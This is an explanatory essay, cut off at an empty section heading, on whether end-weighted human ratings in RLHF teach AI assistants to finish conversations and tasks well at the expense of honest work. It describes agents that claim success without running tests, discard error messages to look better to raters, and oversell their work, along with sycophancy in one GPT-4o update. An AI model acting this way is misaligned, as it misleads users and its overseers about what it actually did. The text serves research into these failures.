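# Do Ratings Teach AI Assistants to End Conversations Well Rather Than Honestly?

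## How a rating becomes a training signal, and what counts as an ending

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. A company then trains the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Much of this further training relies on people's opinions of the model's output. People rate single replies or compare two side by side. The company turns many of these judgments into a score, and training shifts the model towards replies that score well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

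Users tap a thumbs-up after a reply is complete, sometimes after an hour of work. A retrospective rating like this is a judgement of a whole reply, task or conversation, made once it is over. Psychologists found in the early 1990s that retrospective ratings of some experiences depend heavily on the final moments. If ratings of AI assistants do too, training on them would reward a model for ending well, whatever the quality of its earlier work. Whether this happens depends first on what companies collect and what they do with it.

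### From a verdict to a score

Ratings traditionally come from paid annotators. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the standard procedure, in which the model generates two responses to the same prompt and a rater decides which is better according to given criteria. Annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, treats this as a weakness because the guidelines capture what the researchers want, which may differ from what the eventual users want.

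Ordinary users also supply judgements, and a reaction that a company uses as data is called a user signal. When Cooper and Zafiroglu examined ChatGPT in May 2023, users could give a response a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, add a written comment, or ask for a second attempt and mark it as better than the original, worse or the same. Other products offer a heart or show a short survey about a whole session. Researchers can also infer a user's judgement from their next message, such as a complaint or a request for clarification. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) did this with two collections of logged conversations in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. Training on the content of these messages, as well as whether they were positive or negative, improved performance on a test of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. This kind of signal exists only when the user continues the conversation,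 so it never covers the assistant's last reply.

During training a model generates far more text than people could read. Companies therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict how a person would judge a new output. It is typically a language model whose output layer the engineers have replaced, so that it returns a single number. When the data consist of pairs, a common choice (and the one Han and colleagues made for their helpfulness score) is the Bradley–Terry formula, which ties the difference between two scores to the chance that an annotator prefers one reply:

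$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%. Training raises the score of the reply the annotator chose and lowers the other, with the largest changes where the prediction was furthest off. Thumbs or hearts apply to a single reply, so the reward model instead learns the probability that a given reply receives the reaction.

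In both cases, the training data contain the verdict but usually not the reason for it, so any feature of the text that goes along with approval can raise the score. Correctness will raise the score to the extent that people notice it, and so will a cheerful tone or a tidy last paragraph if people approve of those.

Developers then train the assistant against this score. Researchers call the model at this stage the policy, meaning a set of probabilities over possible replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop in which the company gives the model a prompt, has it generate responses, rates them by its reward signals, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more probable.

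Pushed far enough, this goes wrong. The reward model learned from ordinary replies and is unreliable on strange ones, and the policy can drift towards strange ones that happen to score well. The usual protection is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The KL term (for Kullback–Leibler divergence) takes the replies the policy now produces and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. In practice the penalty is cheap for habits the model already had. Suppose the starting model closed one reply in five with a friendly line. Doing so every time, with nothing else changed, costs about $1.6\beta$. Making a habit of a line that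 appeared once in ten thousand replies costs about $9.2\beta$. The drift penalty is therefore a decent guard against gibberish and a weak one against more frequent pleasantries.

Approval is seldom the only component of the reward. OpenAI says it considers whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with its published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the result. In April 2025 it added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal in an update to its model GPT-4o. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the thumbs data, had together weakened the main reward signal.

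Ratings can also shape a model without being part of any reward signal. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and compares its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns with those of the existing model. A company that keeps the version users like better is selecting for whatever made them like it, even if it never trains on their ratings.

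### The peak-end rule

Research on pain gives the reason to suspect that endings in particular influence ratings. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 male students hold one hand in water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in the water for the same 60 seconds and then for 30 more while the temperature rose to about 15 °C, which most of them still found unpleasant, but less so. Asked which trial they would repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) picked the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the short one and half a minute extra. Of the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell at the end, 17 picked the long trial, while the other 11 split almost evenly. A replication without the moment-by-moment discomfort meter gave a similar result, with 24 of 37 choosing the long trial. The explanation,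 now known as the peak-end rule, is that people judge a past episode by something like the average of its most intense moment and its last one, and largely neglect how long it went on. Kahneman and colleagues suspected that first moments dominate some memories, and they allowed that duration matters when an episode is much longer or shorter than people expect. The students were also judging a feeling, whereas someone rating a text is judging an answer that can be wrong and can reread it to check. The part of the rule that might carry over to text is end-weighting, the tendency of a retrospective rating to depend more on the last part than on equally long earlier parts, but this is a hypothesis that the cold-water result cannot settle.

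### Three endings and four behaviours

An AI assistant's "ending" can mean the end of a reply, a task or a conversation. A reply ends with its last sentence or paragraph. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor or a web browser, ends a task with a final report that tells the user what it did and whether it worked. A conversation ends with the last reply before the user leaves, and the assistant usually can't know which reply that will be.

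The rater's position differs in each case. Someone judging a single reply has all of it on the screen. Someone judging a long conversation has to remember the earlier turns or go back to them, which is the situation closest to the cold-water experiment. A user rating an agent's task may read only the final report and never open the files that contain the work. She could then give a rosy report a high rating without any quirk of memory, because she never saw the earlier part, and evidence about agents should be read with that in mind.

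Four behaviours are at issue, each illustrated with an invented example. An upbeat sign-off is a cheerful last line on a single reply. For example, a user asks how to rewire a lamp and gets instructions that leave out unplugging it but end, "You've got this. Enjoy the new light!" A confident summary is a closing that restates the answer with more certainty than the body supports. For example, a reply describes two studies that disagree about a sleep supplement, then ends, "In short, it works."

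An ending can be an agent's final report on a task or the last message of a conversation. A final report can claim success prematurely, as when an agent asked to repair a payment form edits one file, runs no tests and reports, "Fixed! The form now works in every browser." An assistant that got the fee wrong during forty minutes of help with a visa application might end the conversation with a warm farewell: "It has been a joy working on this with you. Safe travels!"

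None of these behaviours is a fault in itself. If the agent ran the tests and they passed, the user needs a plain statement of success. But the behaviours can mislead in different ways. A summary or a claim of success can say false things about the answer or the work. Overselling means describing work as more complete, correct or checked than the available evidence supports. A sign-off or farewell asserts almost nothing, so it leaves the user no worse informed. At worst, it raises the rating of a poor answer without changing the answer, which makes the company's data slightly wrong.

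### What the products ask, and what the companies say they train on

ChatGPT users give a thumbs up or down to a single response, but OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation around it, even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance* (as of August 2026) and the *Data Controls FAQ*. OpenAI's business products are exempt by default. When a user of Anthropic's consumer apps rates a response in either direction, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years, detached from the user's ID, and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?* The version of that page for commercial customers rules out training by default, except on feedback they send through the same button.

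These are permissions, and how much of this data either company uses, and in what form, is mostly not public. OpenAI confirmed one use in its account of the April 2025 update. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI also trained reward models for GPT-4 partly on ChatGPT users' feedback about non-factual answers. Neither company's help page specifies whether training treats a thumb as a rating of the one reply or of the conversation sent with it. The difference matters because a user who taps a thumb thirty turns in may well be rating the whole session. For Meta's assistant, the answer is public. In the reward model that Han and colleagues built from heart reactions, each label applied to one reply, with up to ten turns of conversation as context.

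Ratings of whole sessions are rarer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users "How is Claude doing this session?" According to the product's *Data usage* documentation as of May 2026, the survey records only the rating, and a separate prompt may then ask for permission to upload the transcript. Anthropic states that the responses, including any transcripts shared this way, "cannot be used to train our AI models". The documentation calls the survey a product satisfaction metric and does not say whether satisfaction figures influence which model Anthropic releases. The question can also appear before a session ends. *Disable “How is Claude doing this session” feedback prompts in Claude Code*, a developer's note on switching the survey off, describes it as popping up "mid-flow".

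ChatGPT has at some point also asked users about whole conversations, though the evidence for this is slight. A user-made browser script from June 2025, *chatgpt Set GPT Feedback Display* on Greasy Fork, searches the ChatGPT page for the text "Is this conversation helpful so far?" and for a question about whether the user likes the personality. OpenAI's help page on training data mentions neither question, and what the company does with the answers is not public. Anthropic says it does not train on whole-conversation ratings, which are the ratings that most resemble the choice in the cold-water experiment. If end-weighting across a whole conversation reaches these models, it more likely does so through thumbs on late replies, annotators who judge long exchanges, and decisions about which version to ship.

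Customer-service bots come closer to the standard case, in which a user rates a conversation as it ends. *Conversation Rating*, documentation from the vendor Quickchat AI, describes a rating prompt that appears when the customer closes the chat, after 30 minutes without activity, or after the bot's second message. The results go to a dashboard for the business that runs the bot.

Practice varies among coding agents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had no quick way to rate its responses, according to one user who posted a *Feature Request* on OpenAI's forum asking for thumbs at the end of each conversation. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows the question "How did the agent do?" after some of the agent's turns, so users see it right after the agent's account of its own work. Cursor's developers also train on what users do. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson,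 Trapani and colleagues, describes releasing successive versions of Cursor's coding model, Composer, to users, observing how they respond, and aggregating those responses into reward signals for the next version.

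## Why a rating that favours the ending would reward a good ending

Suppose a company trains an assistant on ratings that people give once a conversation or task is over. The claim that this training will favour good endings over good work depends on four premises.

1. Ratings are end-weighted. This is false if people count a good second turn as much as a good last one, as they might when the whole text is still on the screen.
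2. Training makes a model do more of whatever raises its ratings. This is false if the reward model fails to pick up the raters' taste in endings, or if the drift penalty is so large that the policy hardly moves.
3. A model can improve an ending without improving the work. This is false if raters only like endings that follow from good work, for instance because they check every claim in a final report.
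4. Nothing else in training cancels the gain. This is false if another part of the reward marks down a misleading ending by at least as much as the raters mark it up.

The fourth premise is harder to defeat than it looks, because automated tests can mark down an agent's broken code but usually ignore the message that describes it. The agent then loses the same amount for broken code whether its report is honest or rosy, and people may still rate the rosy report higher. To cancel that advantage, a company needs a signal that depends on the ending itself.

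Some years ago, researchers who train agents from human judgements raised the possibility that ratings favour the ending. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) points out that the usual method assumes raters judge each step separately and add up the results without weighting them. It cites the peak-end rule as a reason to doubt this when people watch behaviour unfold, and its experimenters showed raters short videos side by side partly to reduce the effect. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) gives the example of a holiday-planning agent that learns from customers' star ratings. For chatbots, *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) reports that ratings of later turns tracked the final score more closely than ratings of earlier turns did,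 "suggesting a possible recency bias".

### Two conversations of ten turns

Suppose each turn in two invented conversations has a quality score out of 10. In conversation A, nine turns score 7 and the last scores 4. In conversation B, nine turns score 5 and the last scores 9. The means are 6.7 and 5.4, so A is clearly better. But a rater who follows the peak-end rule, here the average of the best turn and the last, gives A (7 + 4)/2 = 5.5 and B (9 + 9)/2 = 9, and so rates B higher.

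The example is exaggerated because B's last turn counts twice, as both the peak and the end. A milder rater might give the last turn a weight $w$ and spread the rest evenly over the other nine. She scores A at $7 - 3w$ and B at $5 + 4w$, and the two tie when $w$ is 2/7. She prefers B only if she counts the last turn more than 3.6 times as heavily as each of the others, which is a lot.

But training can reward good endings even when the rater doesn't reverse the ranking. Suppose $w$ is 0.2, twice what an even-handed rater would use. This rater still ranks A first, by 6.4 to 5.8. Yet a one-point improvement in the last turn raises her rating by 0.2, while the same improvement in any other turn raises it by about 0.09. If both improvements are equally easy to make, improving the last turn raises the rating more than twice as much for the same effort. This incentive could therefore exist even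 if a study found that people usually pick the better conversation.

### How training enlarges a small preference

The usual training objective, as explained earlier, is the reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the starting model. The policy that maximises it has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of a reply is its old probability times the exponential of its reward over $\beta$, divided by $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, gives a short derivation. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. So the reward minus $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability must be the same for every reply, and solving for the new probability gives the exponential.

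If two replies differ only in that one ends with "You're doing great!", and the phrase adds $d$ to the reward, then everything the replies share cancels and the odds of the phrase grow by a factor of $e^{d/\beta}$.

Suppose $d$ is 0.2 and $\beta$ is 0.1 (both invented). Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 means that the version with the phrase wins 55% of comparisons, so raters prefer it only slightly. The factor $e^{d/\beta}$ is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the starting model used the phrase in 20% of replies, regardless of how good the answer was, the trained model uses it in 65%. Halving $\beta$ raises that to 93%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring replies that the starting model could produce. But with $\beta$ at 0.1, a phrase that the starting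 model used once in ten thousand replies appears in only about seven in ten thousand after training.

Real models don't scatter their pleasantries evenly over good and bad answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. They wrote it with sycophancy in mind, but it holds for any behaviour. Let $g$ be 1 if a reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then, for a given prompt,

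$$\text{change in frequency} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)}{Z}$$

where the covariance runs over the starting model's own replies. (Their $\beta$ is the inverse of the one here.) The behaviour becomes more common exactly when replies that show it have a higher average exponential weight than replies that don't.

This condition concerns correlation, so a sign-off can spread even if raters are indifferent to it, because the starting model happened to attach it to its best answers, or become rarer even if raters like it, because the model used it mainly to round off poor ones. When training is weak, the average rewards of replies with and without the sign-off determine whether it becomes more or less common. Stronger training gives more weight to the few highest-scoring replies, and Shapira and colleagues show that a small number of these can reverse the result.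 They prove a similar theorem for a company that skips this training step and instead has the model write several replies and shows the user the highest-scoring one.

Companies also train more than once. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of training, each starting from the previous round's policy and using it as the new reference, lead to the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ divided by $k$. If the reward stayed the same, a phrase with $d/\beta$ of 0.5 would go from 20% of replies to 29% after one round and 65% after four. In the paper's experiments, however, repeated rounds produced better true performance than lowering $\beta$. All of these formulas describe an ideal optimum, which practical training only approximates.

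### One score for the whole conversation

A rater gives one number, but training has to use it to adjust the probabilities of thousands of tokens (the words and word fragments a model produces one at a time). Researchers call the problem of dividing the number among the tokens credit assignment.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, assigns the reward model's entire score to the last token and gives each earlier token only its share of the drift penalty (*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, 2026). Another model, the critic, predicts the final score from the unfinished text, and a token earns credit when the prediction rises after it. If the critic is accurate, a mistake in the third paragraph would lose credit there.

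Critics are often inaccurate. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that when engineers train the critic with a common setting, the final reward loses 5% of its strength with each token further back, so only 0.6% remains a hundred tokens before the end. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that critics on maths problems distinguished correct from incorrect solutions only near the end, so credit depended more on a token's position than on its contribution.

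The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that the algorithm itself favours endings, whatever raters do. Yuan and colleagues also found an error in the opposite direction, in which early tokens received too much credit at the start of training and the model's answers became shorter. Both papers studied long mathematical reasoning with an automatic check of the answer, which is quite different from a person rating a chat.

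Many newer methods drop the critic. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several attempts at the same prompt, calculates how many standard deviations each attempt's score is above or below the group's average, and applies that figure to every token in the attempt. Suppose conversations A and B are the two attempts, and a peak-end rater scores them 5.5 and 9. The average is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 1.75, so every token the assistant wrote in A gets −1 and every token it wrote in B gets +1. Training then makes A's nine good turns less likely and B's nine mediocre turns more likely.

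*Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) calls this kind of signal "temporally flat", because a useful question, an error and its later correction all receive the same credit. Flat credit can still work well. Wang and colleagues' method reinforces every step of a correct solution equally, and it beat PPO on average across five maths tests.

Flat credit works because good middle turns occur alongside both good and bad endings. Over many conversations, the influence of the endings averages out, leaving each turn's own effect on the rating. A single score therefore makes learning slow and noisy but doesn't bias it towards the ending. That bias comes from the rater, because if her rating hardly depends on the first nine turns, no way of dividing it among the turns can recover her opinion of them.

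### Raters who see only part of the work

The rater discussed so far reads everything but weighs it unevenly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses a rater who sees only part of the work. She forms a belief about what may have happened based on what she can see, then judges by the average value of those possibilities. Standard RLHF treats her judgement as if she had seen everything that happened. Given unlimited data, it selects the policy that looks best to her.

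The overestimation error is the amount by which the rater's estimate exceeds the true value of what the agent did, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the amount by which the estimate falls short of that value, or zero if it doesn't. Compared with another policy, a policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error is higher and it looks better to the rater. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error is lower and it is actually worse. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

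One of their examples concerns an agent that has installed a graphics driver and must decide whether to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for general computing on graphics chips. The rater sees only a log. The agent can stop, try the installation and log any error, or try it with an option that discards error messages. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. A complete installation is worth 11, the driver alone is worth 1, a logged failure is worth −4, and a hidden failure is worth −5 because the rater dislikes concealment.

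If only the driver appears in the log, the agent may have stopped or may have hidden a failure. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at (1 − 5)/2 = −2, which is better than the −4 she gives to a failure she can see.

| What the agent does about CUDA | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Attempts it and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
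| Attempts it and discards any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Discarding errors is worse than logging them but looks better to the rater, so RLHF selects it. This is deceptive inflation, and the average overestimate is 1.5. With these values, hiding errors earns a better rating as long as the rater puts the chance of concealment below five in six, so even a fairly suspicious rater would reward it. When Lang and colleagues ran the training with a simulated rater, the policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at the calculated threshold.

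More suspicion can cause the other failure, overjustification. Suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the rater is 90% confident that a silent log conceals a failure. The best choice is to stop, which is worth 1, but the rater values the resulting log at −4.4. An openly logged attempt is worth −2.5, and the rater values it at the same amount. RLHF therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the logged attempt proves that it hid nothing. In another of the paper's examples, the agent fills the log with detail that the rater would rather not read.

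The main theorem is that if the same events always produce the same log, and the policy that looks best is worse than the truly best policy, then it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. The trained policy looks better than the truly best one but is worse, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error than the truly best policy, a lower underestimation error, or both.

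The theory assumes a rater who calculates expected values, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic, though they regard it as an optimistic assumption. They also leave out agents that tell the rater how the task went, as an agent does in a final report. If the agent above had hidden its failure and written "CUDA installed successfully," a rater who believed it would have valued the failed job at 11 instead of −2. The incentive to oversell could therefore be stronger than in their model, unless raters learn to distrust reports. A rater who knew exactly how often the agent hid failures, and reasoned perfectly from that, would not overrate it on average.

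Some evidence suggests that raters' beliefs affect their judgements as the theory requires. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand. They sometimes believed the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, and so rewarded the wrong behaviour. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which priming people with different ideas of what an agent could do changed which behaviour they preferred.

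*RLHS* (2025) extends the point from what raters can't see to outcomes they can't yet know. A user who rates travel advice at the end of a chat hasn't taken the trip yet, so she has to guess how it will go, and a confident ending can affect her guess.

### Objections

*MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for long conversations, observes that the widely used preference datasets consist mainly of single exchanges, or of longer conversations in which only the final turn differs. In those longer conversations, the earlier turns are the same in both options, so an annotator can only reward a better final turn, which is what she should reward.

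This is a strong objection to the claim about whole conversations. It doesn't affect the claim about single replies, although the rater has much less to remember in that case. The objection may also weaken with time. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes research that has moved from optimising single replies to optimising entire conversations. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) argues for comparing whole conversations because some early turns have effects that only show later. That is a good reason to compare whole conversations, but end-weighting could also do the most damage in those comparisons.

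Another objection is that users usually decide when a conversation stops, and an assistant that can't tell which turn will be the last can't save its best work for it. It can, however, end every reply as if the user were about to leave. Suppose a conversation lasts ten turns, a warm line adds $d$ to the rating when it comes last, and each of the nine earlier warm lines lowers the rating by $c$ because it is slightly tiresome. The habit raises the rating whenever $d$ is more than nine times $c$. That seems possible for a short pleasantry, but less so for a long one. Users also sometimes signal that they are finished by writing "thanks, that's everything." The objection hardly applies to agents, which usually decide for themselves when to stop working and write the final report.

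The objection that most narrows the argument is that a good ending can be part of good service. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that people who compare short segments of an agent's behaviour care about the situations in which the segments begin and end, as well as the reward collected along the way. This is sensible, because an agent that finishes in a good position has better prospects. The same can be true of a conversation. If B's last turn fixed the user's problem and A's last turn broke something that had been working, B may well have served the user better, and a rater who prefers it has made no mistake. The means of 6.7 and 5.4 weight all turns equally, although some turns often matter more to the user than others.

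An end-weighted rating therefore creates a bad incentive only if some endings raise the rating without leaving the user better off, such as a cheerful line after a wrong answer or a claim of success after a failed installation. To test whether such endings raise the rating, an experimenter would have to vary the ending, keep the work the same, and see whether the rating changes.

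## Whether people's ratings of conversations depend more on the last turns

The first premise of the argument is that people who rate a conversation after it ends give more weight to its last turns. For conversations with machines, the direct evidence comes from two studies of chatbots built before ChatGPT. Both found that the later part of a conversation predicts its rating better than the earlier part. But the later part can predict the rating better even if raters don't give it extra weight, and both results have other plausible explanations.

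### Six turns and a final score

Smith, Hsu and colleagues at Facebook AI Research compared several ways of judging chatbots in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*. In one of them, a crowdworker played a character described in two sentences and chatted with a bot until each side had spoken six times. As each of the bot's replies arrived, the worker marked whether it was engaging, human-like or interesting. At the end, the worker scored the bot from 1 to 5 on three similar qualities. The team tested four related chatbots and kept an average of 68 final scores for each, or about 270 conversations in total.

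The team then used a regression to find the six weights, one per turn, that best reproduce the final scores from the marks. The weight on the fifth turn, for example, estimates how much the final score rises when the fifth reply gets a better mark and the other five marks stay the same. The weights were generally higher for later turns. They would have been about the same if workers had counted every turn equally and their marks had been equally informative. Smith and colleagues describe the higher weights only as a possible recency bias, and suggest that workers may remember the latest turns better.

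The team had reason to be cautious, because about 270 conversations is a small sample for estimating six separate weights. The final scores also varied more than the study's other measures when they divided the data into chunks.

The opening turns may have received low weights because they were mostly greetings. In another part of the study, workers chose between replies from two different bots at every turn. Their choices split more evenly in the first turn or two, and the paper suggests that pleasantries may be harder to judge. If a mark on "Hi, how are you?" contains little information about the bot, the regression will give it a small weight, even if the worker cares about all six turns equally. This could explain low weights at the start, but not a rise that continues after the greetings end.

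Marks on late turns may also predict the final score because they include an opinion of the earlier turns. If a worker has been bored for five turns and marks down the sixth reply partly for that reason, her sixth mark is close to a rating of the whole conversation. It then predicts her final score well even if she gives the last turns no extra weight. She also gives that mark just before the final score, in the same interface, and according to a footnote in the paper, combining the two tasks may make their results correlate.

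Older psychology research doesn't settle whether early or late turns should affect ratings more. The paper's review describes both a primacy effect, in which early information dominates a judgement, and a recency effect, in which the latest information does. Recency is stronger when people judge immediately, while the latest information is fresh, and many chat products ask for a rating at that point.

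### Predicting the rating from half a conversation

The other, much larger study comes from the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition in which university teams built chatbots for casual conversation. Members of the public talked to the chatbots through Alexa devices and rated them from 1 to 5. *Tartan* (Larionov, Kaden and colleagues, 2018) describes Carnegie Mellon University's entry. The team trained a neural network to predict a conversation's rating from its text, using 15,576 conversations rated by the users who had held them.

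With the whole conversation, the network's root mean squared error (roughly the size of a typical miss, with large misses counting more) was 1.04 rating points. The error was 1.44 with only the first half and 1.24 with only the second half. Larionov and colleagues concluded that the last impression matters more than the first, though the network was most accurate with the whole conversation.

They called this a first step. One of the two problems they named was that the first half of a conversation was more structured. Tartan, for instance, began by greeting the user and asking how they were. If most conversations start in much the same way, we can't learn much from their first halves about why people rated some a 5 and others a 2.

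An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a rater scores each conversation by averaging the quality of its two halves. Quality has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across first halves and 1.5 points across second halves. If the quality of the two halves is unrelated, the second half accounts for 90% of the variance in her ratings. It would therefore be far more useful than the first half to a network predicting those ratings, even though she gives both halves the same weight.

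The other problem is that users can leave whenever they like. If the bot misunderstands a question three times and the user gives up, the failure comes at the end of the conversation because the user stopped there. If the user then gives a low rating, the second half of the conversation predicts that rating because it contains the failure. But the user might have rated the conversation just as low if the same failure had come in the middle and they had kept talking. The data can't be used to tell whether users penalize failures more when they come last or equally wherever they occur.

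Smith and colleagues' conversations don't have this problem, because each ended after six turns, however badly it was going. The two studies agree even though only one has the breakdown confound, which mildly supports the end-weighting hypothesis. But routine openings could have produced much of the pattern in both.

### A politer way to hang up

The Tartan team also came across more direct evidence about the effect of endings. Amazon's rules required a bot to stop immediately when Amazon's software detected that the user wanted to leave. The software often missed the cue, so the team added a goodbye script that asked whether the user wanted to stop and exchanged pleasantries before ending the conversation. Users rated conversations that ended with the script 11% higher than those that Amazon's software cut off. The team thought the script was unlikely to have improved the conversations and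 suggested that users' opinions are fleeting, so that a positive ending made the whole exchange seem better.

This is a small example of the behaviour at issue, since a few pleasantries were associated with a higher rating for a conversation that was already over. The team considered the two groups of conversations otherwise indistinguishable and attributed the difference to the script. However, it did not assign the endings at random. The user's parting words determined which ending she got, and a person who tells the bot to "stop" may already think less of it than one who ends the conversation politely.

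Differences between users are large enough to matter here. In the same data, users who said at the start that they were in a great mood gave ratings more than 1.4 points higher, on average, than users who said they were unhappy. In *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations*, Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues (2022) found that more agreeable users gave an experimental chatbot higher ratings, although agreeableness and extraversion together explained only 4.5% of the variation. Only 307 of the 760 users in that study left a rating, so any effect of endings on the data comes from a minority who may not resemble the rest.

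### Studies of current assistants

BlenderBot and Tartan made small talk, which has no correct answer. A user who asks a modern assistant for a tax calculation has a more definite result to judge, so the ending could affect her rating less. Repeating Smith and colleagues' regression on current assistants would require the same users to rate both the individual turns and the whole conversation. A search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that reports both ratings, and none that randomly varies a conversation's ending and then collects ratings of the whole conversation.

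Several studies come close to collecting both turn scores and an overall rating. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used 1,833 conversations in Chinese in which 115 people planned recipes, gifts, trips or a course of study with an assistant. After each conversation, the participants scored every assistant turn from 1 to 5, giving 8,060 scores. The questionnaire also asked about qualities of the whole conversation, such as memory and detail, but the paper's description of it mentions no overall rating. Adding that question would have allowed the regression on nearly seven times as many conversations as Smith and colleagues had. The paper's supplementary dataset has a satisfaction score for each session but none for the turns.

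Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026), in *MemUse*, had 40 people talk to an AI diary companion over four months and rate each of 1,872 sessions from 1 to 7. The users didn't rate individual turns, but the team looked for particular events within sessions, such as a user mentioning something they had told the companion before. In 48 sessions where this happened, ratings were higher when the companion's reply showed that it remembered, by 0.56 of a user's usual spread of ratings, with a wide confidence interval of 0.12 to 0.98. With many more such sessions, researchers could test whether remembering near the end affects the rating more than remembering early on.

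The same study suggests a limit on how much endings can matter. Nine of the 40 users gave nearly the same rating every time, so their ratings could hardly reward a good ending or good work. The team excluded these users from its analysis of satisfaction.

*Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) reports satisfaction scores for coding assistants' replies in real multi-turn conversations, but a language model produced the scores. Human reviewers agreed with the model in over 87% of cases. The reviewers based their judgments partly on thanks or complaints in the user's next message. The last reply in a conversation has no next message, so the evidence is weakest for the reply that matters most to the hypothesis.

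Two experiments examined endings or farewells but didn't measure how people rated a conversation. In *Designing nudge agents that promote human altruism* (2021), people watched a video in which the most intense moment and the ending were either both positive or both negative. They then said how much of an imaginary 1,000 yen they would give the robot in the video. The average was 512 yen after the positive version and 409 after the negative one, a difference of roughly a third of a standard deviation. Because the most intense moment and the ending changed together, the ending may account for only part of the difference. In an experiment in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), participants chatted with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then received a farewell message from it. They then answered questions about their reactions to the message, such as how curious they were about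 what the bot would say next.

### How large an effect to expect

Research on other experiences gives a rough idea of how much the last turns might affect ratings of conversations. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 effect sizes and found a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.66) between retrospective ratings and the peak and end of an experience. The experience's overall average predicted the ratings about as well, its beginning less well, and its duration hardly at all.

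A correlation of 0.58 is large, but it applies to the peak and the end together, so the end's separate contribution is unknown. The result for the overall average also makes this correlation harder to interpret, because experiences with good peaks and endings tend to be good on average too. Even someone who weighed every moment equally would give ratings that correlate with the peak and the end.

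There is some dispute about whether endings matter because they are last. *Questioning the End Effect*, an article listed by Stanford's business school, reports experiments that reproduced the usual findings but traced them to other processes. It concludes that people don't give the final moments extra weight simply because of their position. For reports of everyday wellbeing, Back (2025) found that peak and end effects depended on whether the question was global or more specific. If the same holds for chatbots, the ending could affect answers to "How did the agent do?" and "Was the code correct?" by different amounts.

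### An experiment that would separate the explanations

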